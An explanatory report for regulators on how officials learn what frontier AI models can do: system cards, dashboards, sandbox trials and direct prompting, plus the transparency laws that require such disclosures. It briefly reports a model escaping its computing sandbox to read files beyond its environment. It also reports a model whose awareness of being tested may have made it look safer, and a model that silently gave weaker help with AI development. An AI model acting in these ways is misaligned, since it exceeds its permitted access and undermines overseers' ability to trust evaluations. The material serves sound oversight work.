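# Hands-on access to AI models compared with written evaluation reports for regulators and legislators

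## How officials can learn what an AI model does

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence need to know what particular AI models can do, and much of the available information is in documents written by the companies that build the models. Officials can also look at test results directly, watch a trial, or use a model themselves. These models are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer typed requests (prompts) and can operate a computer when connected to other software.

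An official who wants to know whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network can read the developer's report, explore results on an interactive page, supervise a trial of a product, or type prompts into the model. The answers can differ a good deal, partly because the tests differ and partly because the official is often answering a different question with each method.

### What the hospital question asks

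In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish two things that the word "model" can refer to. They call the trained neural network the model, and the application a company builds from it, with an interface and safety filters, the system. Much of the practical difference between the two comes from safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests or block harmful answers.

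Anthropic, a leading American developer, offers the same model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to anyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November successors. Officials worried about what the public could do with the model now should ask about Fable, while those worried about stolen models or failed safeguards should ask about Mythos.

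Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available means, so a model that only repeats what a web search would turn up gives the intruder little uplift. It is hard to measure because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology example from the November system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Both the graders and the participants were judging a situation that nobody had observed. The same graders never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a large estimated uplift in speed went together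 with plans that they thought unlikely to work.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a stated method and scoring rule. One evaluation in Anthropic's September card is relevant to the hospital. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes that an earlier model had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. They told it to turn one into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Each trial scored zero for no progress, half a point for partial control and one point for a working exploit. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials.

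That number is striking, but its meaning is narrow. Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws, and the test setup left out some of the browser's outer defences. An attacker would need to take several more steps to reach a hospital's patient records, and this test covered none of them.

### Four routes to an answer

The routes differ in who controls each stage of the work. The table gives the usual arrangement, and individual programmes depart from it.

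| Route | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who sees the raw outputs | Who writes the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a system card | The developer | The developer, with some outside testers | The developer; outside testers see their own | The developer |
| Exploring a dashboard | The dashboard's operator, or the authors of the tests on it | The operator, or developers who submit scores | Readers too, if the operator publishes them | The operator, though readers make their own comparisons |
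| Supervising a sandbox trial | The firm and the regulator, by agreement | The firm | The firm, and the regulator as far as the terms allow | The firm, the regulator or both |
| Typing prompts | The official | The official | The official | Nobody, unless the official takes notes |

System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; conference version 2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a standard document with each model, describing its uses, limits and test results. They named policy makers and regulators among the readers, who could learn from it which "questions to ask of a model". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine headings, which include model details, intended use, training data, metrics, ethical considerations and caveats. According to *A framework for fostering transparency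 in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), a model card was meant to fill a page or two. That length is about right for one of the worked examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs. The other example was a program that detects abusive comments.

A system card also covers the safeguards around the model, and it can run past 200 pages, as Anthropic's September card does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards and threat modelling (working out who might misuse the model, and how). An official with the hospital in mind would turn to the cybersecurity part and find a rating. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports one such rating, which OpenAI gave after expert testers found that the model could discover unknown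 flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and build working exploits for them. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers. It judged that the model is useful to attackers who use known techniques and still depends on people for large operations, but is getting closer to the upper tier. Each company wrote its own scale, so the official cannot rank the two models by comparing their ratings.

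A dashboard, an interactive page where readers can filter, compare and trace test results, makes models easier to compare, provided they have taken the same test. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, show what such a comparison can add, even without a dashboard. The institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) imitates a well-defended corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 tests there, that GPT-6 Astra passed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. The older model's failures show that the range was not simply easy. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, adds that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a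 lot longer". Of the public evidence here, this comes closest to answering the hospital question, but someone would still have to argue that results from a simulated company apply to a real hospital, with its own equipment and staff watching the network.

Officials will encounter two meanings of the word "sandbox". A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with guidance or relaxed rules. Finance, medicine and the EU's AI law all have versions of it. In computing, a sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Anthropic was using the computing sense when it disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a sandbox vulnerability during an outside partner's testing and read files beyond its environment.

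Suppose a firm wants to sell hospitals an assistant that summarises patient notes. A supervised trial in a regulatory sandbox could show whether the assistant leaks records or gives an intruder a new way into the network. It would reveal little about whether the model inside the assistant could help a criminal attack another hospital, because the regulator has agreed to examine only the firm's product.

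The last of the four routes is self-directed probing, in which an official with direct query access (the ability to send prompts to a model and read its answers) tries prompts of their own choosing without a fixed plan. It is the only route on which the official controls the whole test, although the official does not control which model answers. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that the filters fired consistently across all its cyber capability tests and concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. It therefore published cyber results only for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. An official who probes Fable 5.1's cyber capabilities may be learning about Opus 4.8, while a colleague who reads the system card learns about a model that the public cannot use, so their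 reports could both be accurate and still contradict each other.

### Black box, grey box, white box

Typing prompts is the shallowest form of access to a working model. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access using terms from software testing. A tester with black-box access chooses inputs and sees only outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or part of the activity inside the network. White-box access lets the tester see the whole model and modify it, including by further training. The paper also includes "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

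Sources differ on exactly what white-box access includes. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes training data. An official who is promised "white-box access" should therefore get a list of what it includes. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives a reasonable starting list: documentation, data, code and models, and often the software needed to run the model in its normal setting.

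The dispute over how deep testers' access must go matters most for government testing institutes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, the shallowest kind, as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. It describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". For Fable 5.1, that is true of the system as a whole, including its filters and substitute model, but not of the underlying model.

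### Three kinds of official

Officials' trials of a model can differ widely. Legislators and their staff write laws and question witnesses on dozens of subjects, and may have an afternoon for AI. Few have a background in computer security, and Hurel and colleagues judge that policymakers still have limited knowledge of how developers build, test and safeguard these models. A legislator who gets a fluent page of instructions for breaking into a hospital network probably cannot tell whether they would work.

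Sector regulators, who supervise an industry such as banking or medical devices, have legal powers over firms and know their field well. A health regulator may understand how hospital networks fail but never have tested a language model. Supervised trials suit these officials because they already oversee the kind of product being tested.

Government specialists test models full time at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can run thousands of planned tests, check whether an exploit works, and sometimes use a model before its release or without its safeguards. Most other officials learn about this work from written reports, so a legislator still depends on someone else's choice of tests, although government specialists now make that choice instead of the developer.

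### Justified trust

Trust in a model, or in a claim about it, is justified when the evidence a person has seen supports it. An official who declares a model harmless after one polite refusal may be correct by luck, but their trust is not justified. Whether trust is justified also depends heavily on how the claim is worded. One working exploit, checked by someone competent, is enough to establish that a model can produce an exploit, but establishing that it won't takes far more than one refusal.

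If a model complies with a harmful request with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that complies with roughly one request in four would still refuse ten in a row about 5% of the time, so ten refusals cannot rule out a compliance rate that high by the usual 95% standard. A thousand straight refusals lower the limit to about three in a thousand. Even these limits are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the prompts resemble those a determined attacker would send, and an official's prompts probably don't.

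Officials who try a model themselves can still misjudge it. If Fable 5.1 passes an official's requests to an older model, the official will underrate the newer model's capability and may also overrate its safety by assuming that the filters are unbreakable. Anthropic describes getting around them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

Experts can overrate a model too. In a survey for an April 2026 system card, Anthropic's technical staff estimated the productivity gain from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, at around fourfold on average, while the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up less than twofold. METR, an outside organisation that tests models, wrote in its assessment for the September card that it suspected the staff's figures were too high, though it had not set out to check Anthropic's method. The staff used the model in their daily work and had far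 more practice with it than any legislator will get. Yet when Anthropic explained why it thought Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, it ranked its staff's extensive everyday use of the model first as evidence, ahead of its measurements of research speed. Experiments can test how well a few prompts serve people with much less experience.

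## What developers' written reports tell officials

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day it released the models. One of the card's safety claims is that the model has not reached CB-2, the higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. A legislator would probably see this claim as one line in a briefing, without any of the evidence.

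### From the claim back to the test

Part of the evidence comes from two exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 and wrote reports, which graders then scored. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth exercise thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

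These groups are small. If 13 people in a random sample of 16 hold a view, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider population that holds it is roughly 57% to 93%. The real uncertainty is larger, because teammates don't form their opinions independently.

The comparison with an earlier model is even less reliable. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days on average without Mythos 5.2, almost 80% more than the equivalent figure for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, or seven and a half times the 16 hours in the participants' question. Some of the increase over Opus 5.5 presumably reflects a better model, but some could come from more ambitious reports or from graders with different habits, and the two averages don't show how much each contributed.

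The graders' low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion. In the card, Anthropic attributes the scores partly to the model's poor judgement. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. But the teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. Fixing those tools would not require a better model, so the exercise may understate what a well-equipped team could do.

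An official also needs to know which version the claim describes. The teams used Mythos 5.2, so the claim describes what the model could do for someone who got past Fable 5.2's biology safeguards or had permission to work without them.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic never gives a number that would have crossed it. He thinks such decisions rest on "vibes", though he finds most of them good. Judgement has some merit here, because estimated speed rose sharply while the plans stayed weak, and a trigger based on either measure alone would have been crude. But outsiders cannot predict, or afterwards verify, when Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research among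 the changes since its previous edition. A reader comparing "not reached" in two cards therefore needs to check that both refer to the same threshold.

Readers cannot regrade the teams' reports, and developers have a good reason to keep such material private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers withhold details of their chemical and biological threat models so that attackers can't use them. An official who has read the card can reasonably conclude that, in two short exercises, experts saw real help with literature review and computation but also weak plans. The card does not show that a better-equipped team with several months would fail.

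The card also gives little or no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness using interpretability tools, which examine activity inside the network. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the finding that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. That awareness could have made the model look safer than it is, and without an estimate of the effect, readers can't correct for it.

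### What the law requires in writing

American developers published system cards voluntarily until January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect. The law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it sets stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information counts as the report. The act doesn't prescribe any particular test, and a developer that used no outside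 evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

Under the law, a single incident is "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so an ordinary attack on one hospital's network would usually not qualify.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI developers, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model that poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

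| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework (large developers) | Annual review; changes within 30 days | The public |
| SB 53 transparency report | Before or at deployment | The public |
| SB 53 summary of risk from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
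| SB 53 incident report | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| EU Model Report | By market release; the full version may follow up to 15 business days later | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where the risks make one necessary |
| EU serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

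The Model Report is more detailed than anything California makes public. In it, a developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The developer must also attach any reports from outside evaluators, along with random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a claim like the one about CB-2, an AI Office official could therefore read some of what the graders read and ask what would have changed the answer. The office also has the legal power to test models itself.

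Members of the European Parliament have no such right to the full report. California exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, although the authorities may pass incident reports to the state legislature. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

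Brundage and colleagues compared the kinds of risk covered by the EU code and California's SB 53. They found that the code fully includes deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, while SB 53 includes them only in part. The code partially covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but SB 53 leaves them out, so a legislator worried about teenagers and companion apps would learn little from a report written to comply with SB 53.

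### What a report can show that prompting cannot

The most obvious advantage of written reports is their scale. The Firefox test in Anthropic's September card ran to 250 trials, too many for anyone to repeat in a free afternoon. METR's September 2026 summary of its work on Mythos 5.1 drew on scores from 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), which Anthropic supplied. It also used a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research at the company.

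Reports can also cover models that officials cannot query. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* includes unreleased models and discusses at length the harm that could arise from the company's internal use. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers may deploy some dangerous systems only internally, or give them only to certain customers, which limits what anyone can learn from public products. Officials also could not have reached the finding about evaluation awareness by querying a model, because it depended on seeing inside the network.

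When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a passage in the model's 319-page system card described interventions that made Claude less effective at helping users build advanced language models, for instance with training infrastructure or chip design. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage the next day under a heading that warned users they would never know if the model stopped helping them. Anger spread quickly. Anthropic apologised in a statement to the magazine WIRED, which Willison also quotes, and promised to make the safeguards visible. Two days after the release, Anthropic noted in a changelog that it had revised the description.

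An official trying Fable 5 would have received a slightly worse answer with no hint of the reason. The written disclosure made the policy public, and critics could hold the company to its exact wording. But finding the passage in 319 pages took an alert reader, and most legislators' offices don't have staff to spare for that.

Published cards also let people who have never used a model compare companies and years. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were. SB 53 makes the published record more reliable by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a court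 finding that a system card misled the public would harm them more than the fine.

### Interested authors and short deadlines

The company that writes a system card also wants to sell the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow an assessment or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. This conflict of interest does not necessarily make the numbers false. Anthropic included unflattering results in the November card, such as the model's poor judgement in the biology exercises. The conflict is more likely to affect choices that the text does not reveal, such as which tests to run, when to stop, and what counts as crossing a threshold.

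Outside testing is the usual remedy, but Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often described it badly. As of December 2025, public reporting was "sparse and inconsistent". Cards sometimes mentioned third-party evaluators only in general terms, left out their methods, or didn't name them. Most testers had the same access as ordinary users. Those with early access worked under confidential contracts and seldom had more than a few weeks, often only days.

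The paper relied on the experience of its 48 authors where published sources were lacking. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper also predates Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which do better on at least one count by naming METR and including a summary that METR drafted.

The terms of that work still need careful reading. METR (2026) wrote the summary in the Mythos 5.2 card under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. Its observations dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and concerned an early snapshot of the model. By the time the card came out, METR had finished a separate assessment based on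 much more internal information, and it directed readers there for its broader view. Mowshowitz reports that the assessment's central estimate was that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have declared that its threshold for automated research had been crossed. An official who read only the card's summary would have missed the strongest evidence in that dispute.

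Limited time and a shortage of hard tasks restrict what testers can conclude. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, according to its June 2026 summary. For Opus 5.5, METR tested the model over ten business days using five tasks. It stated in its September 2026 summary that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so its evaluation did not confirm that the model is below them.

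Outside reviewers sometimes see only the developer's own document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a fairly light review for METR, based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected better terms in future, after Anthropic made an announcement about access for independent evaluators. Reviewers who see only the developer's report will have trouble finding facts it omits, though they can find weak arguments in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice, including METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, at the lowest level.

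Corrections suggest that the writing can be rushed. The day after publishing its card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to the wrong model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. The June changelog for Fable 5 records an added credit for an outside organisation's contribution to a biology test and corrections to several figures that named the wrong model. None of these errors overturned a safety conclusion, and publishing a changelog is good practice. But two of the corrections concerned outsiders' work, which officials might rely on most. Officials who quote a card in its first week should note the date of the version they used.

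### Scores for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023, tracks openness across AI companies. Each company can earn up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses, from the sources of its training data to how it handles misuse. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 41.

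IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. A middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral's score fell 37 points, Meta's 29, OpenAI's 14, Google's 6 and Anthropic's 5.

The fall in the average score from 58 overstates how much individual companies changed. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and added new ones. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did poorly, with DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. The other nine companies average about 49, which is still well below 58, but the older figure covered a different set of companies and an easier test. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report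 fell from 74% to 30% in a year, which is a clearer sign of declining openness. Anthropic was among those that did not submit one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. For an official reading a system card, this matters more than the ranking. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability warrants, and a benchmark table doesn't show by how much. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than other companies'.

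### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer document at the end of April.

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to be open about how they assess risks and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in the process. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking this pledge. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their work. Google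 replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through its usual safety checks, including some by the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties.

The signatories wanted to know who had tested Gemini and when. All of them could have used the model themselves, but its answers would not have been evidence of either. The later documents answered only part of the question. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, frequently mentioned third-party assessments without naming the people or organisations involved.

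SB 53 would now require a large developer to publish its report by the time it deploys a model, which seems to address the letter directly. But the law exempts giving a model to outsiders primarily so that they can help develop or evaluate it, and a company that called a public launch "experimental" might try to rely on that exemption. Its position would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the model for their ordinary work, but the wording could still allow the same dispute that Google and the parliamentarians had in 2025.

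## Dashboards that let readers explore test results

An official who uses written reports to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with its rivals has to open several companies' documents, and the companies may have run different tests, or the same test in different ways. A dashboard can put the results side by side. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that gathers published test results for thousands of language models and warns readers about what each result leaves out.

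### From a headline score to a particular test

Evaluation Cards compiles existing test results rather than running its own tests. Its scores come from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of results from common testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. Its benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to read a benchmark's paper and online files and fill in a standard form. Public catalogues supply basic facts about the models, such as release dates.

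Different sources may call the same model "gpt-4" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so software has to match their records. It first looks for the exact name in a list of known names, then looks again ignoring capitals and punctuation, and finally removes a few known endings. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for a person to check. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 by hand and found that the software correctly identified 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Misidentifying a benchmark can make results from two different tests look like conflicting results from one.

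The site then places every score in a five-level hierarchy. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

| Level | What it means | In the MATH example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection of benchmarks that someone publishes under one name; not every benchmark belongs to one | Artificial Analysis |
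| Benchmark | One set of problems with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

So the claim means that GPT-5 got 99.4% of one part of MATH-500 right, according to Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest also comes from Artificial Analysis, and may differ from the 99.4% because it covers the whole benchmark. A company and its critics could cite public results 14 points apart.

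### Four warnings and a plain-language view

The site attaches four signals to the results.

| Signal | What it tells the reader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Which basic settings are missing that someone would need to repeat the test | It checks only a few settings and ignores others, such as hardware |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark has an entry | A full description can belong to a poor test |
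| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | It relies on what the source says about its relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations | It uses the same threshold for every test, large or small |

The comparability signal is less reliable on tests with few questions. On a test with 100 questions, a difference of six answers is enough to trigger the warning, and a model that answers with some randomness could produce that difference by chance. The same percentage gap on a test with 5,000 questions would almost certainly reflect a real difference in the model or the setup.

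Visitors first see a summary mode, which Reuel and colleagues designed for regulators, policy staff and other readers without a technical background. Researchers can switch to a more detailed view of the same records. The detailed view lists missing settings by name, while the summary displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This is easier to read but slightly imprecise, since one of the settings limits the answer's length, which isn't really a matter of prompting. Each benchmark also has three short notes on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

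The team developed the summary mode from interviews it held between February and April 2026. The paper's abstract mentions ten interviews, but its appendix lists 12 people, five of them in policy roles. All the policy interviewees thought policymakers needed clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. All of them also wanted to know who had reported a result, and most asked whether someone else could repeat it. The demand for fuller documentation came mainly from policy staff and others who have to base decisions on the scores. One interviewee described the time saved by having the information in one place as "huge".

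The five interviewees were not typical officials. Two ran evaluations at government agencies without regulatory powers, and another led an evaluation team at a European government agency. The others were a policy assistant in the EU and the head of policy at a non-profit. None was a legislator, and the team recruited everyone through its own contacts. The interviews are decent evidence of what specialists think policymakers need. The team has not yet tested whether a legislator's aide would draw the right conclusion from the summary mode, but it plans a systematic usability study.

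### What the audit counted

Reuel and colleagues also used the site to audit the public record. On 4 June 2026, the site held results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. The paper's abstract gives the number of results as 101,843 and the body gives it as 101,955, a difference too small to affect the findings.

To check whether others could repeat the tests, the team sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail. For most tests, the site checks for only two details: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum length of its answer. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. Both settings can change a score. For example, a model that reaches the length limit halfway through a long calculation gets no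 credit for a problem it might have solved.

For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task with tools, the site also checks for the test plan and the limits the testers set. Every combination lacked both. These omissions matter more than the overall figure to an official considering the hospital question, because breaking into a network is an agentic task.

"Missing" here means missing from the database. If a developer gave the temperature in a paragraph of its system card and the software picked up only the score, the setting could count as missing. Reuel and colleagues treat these as gaps in the public record, and they found the worst ones in developers' own reporting. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' entries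 contained none. The way the software collects developers' results may partly explain the zero.

A similar doubt applies to the finding that the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete (three of 28 fields). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. The median benchmark is therefore probably one that the project hasn't processed yet, and its creators may have documented it well elsewhere.

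The audit's figure for independent checking is more reliable. Of 49,865 pairs of one model and one benchmark, 98.2% had a single reporter, so readers had no second score for comparison. That reporter was often not the developer. For example, outsiders supplied 87% of the 213 results for GPT-5. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The safety figure covers only benchmarks in the collection, so it does not apply to an exercise like Anthropic's with bacteriophages, which outsiders cannot simply repeat.

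The last headline figure comes from 181 groups in which several organisations had reported scores for the same model on the same metric. The audit found that the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of these groups (51.9%). The 181 groups are a tiny part of the collection, and nobody chose them to be representative, so the figure does not mean that half of all AI test scores are wrong.

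Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2% of the model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporter diverged, and they present the two figures as equivalent, although they measure different things. About 900 pairs had more than one reporter, but 181 groups can cover at most 181 pairs, so more than 700 apparently had no scores that the site could compare. Counting those pairs as agreement makes reported scores look more consistent than they are. The 51.9% figure better reflects how often scores diverge when they can be compared, though it comes from a small sample.

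Some of the disagreements may not be real. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations might have tested different models. The warning doesn't establish that either organisation made a mistake, but it gives officials a reason to ask which model each one tested.

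### Good paperwork for a poor test

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could use the site for "safetywashing" by presenting a high completeness score, which measures only the documentation, as evidence of good testing. The site gives no grades or pass marks, partly to discourage this, but the team admits it cannot fully prevent the misreading.

Readers could mistake a well-documented benchmark for a relevant one. MMLU-Pro's record has 26 of the 28 fields filled in, which makes it one of the better-documented benchmarks in the collection, but someone worried about hospital networks would still learn very little from a multiple-choice test.

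The site also omits most of what happened before publication, including whether the testers made trial runs or changed their method halfway through. It has a field for a link to a preregistration, a public plan that testers file before they begin, but no record in the collection included a link. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether an organisation ran a test once or ran it five times and published the best score.

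There is also no separate field yet for contamination, the overlap between a model's training data and the test questions. Reuel and colleagues consider this field their most important planned addition. They let readers decide whether a score is good enough for a particular use.

### Trying a model inside its documentation

Evaluation Cards let readers explore scores but not try a model. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied a page that allowed both. They first showed mock-ups to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then interviewed 20 analysts who used a working version. The analysts used AI models in their jobs, mostly in business, but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science.

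The model was a small sentiment classifier, which labels a sentence as positive or negative. Each analyst began with the standard model card and then saw a demonstration of the interactive one. On the interactive card they could type their own sentences, upload data, disagree with the model's label, and see how accuracy changed for sentences that mentioned particular groups, such as veterans.

After reading the standard card, almost half the analysts could not correctly say what the model did, even though it did only one simple thing. Four thought it sorted text into some kind of category but couldn't predict its output. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand.

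It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to the interaction. The interactive card also had plainer language and a short summary at the top, while the standard documentation was spread over two cards, which confused people. The analysts always saw the interactive version second, after they had had some time to work out what the model was. They said they would prefer the new card even without its interactive parts, so better editing alone might have produced much of the improvement.

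Still, fifteen analysts said the interactive card helped by letting them add examples. With the standard card, they would have had to install the model and write code to test it seriously. Several people liked being able to check a claim for themselves, and one was glad not to be "just taking" the developer's word for it.

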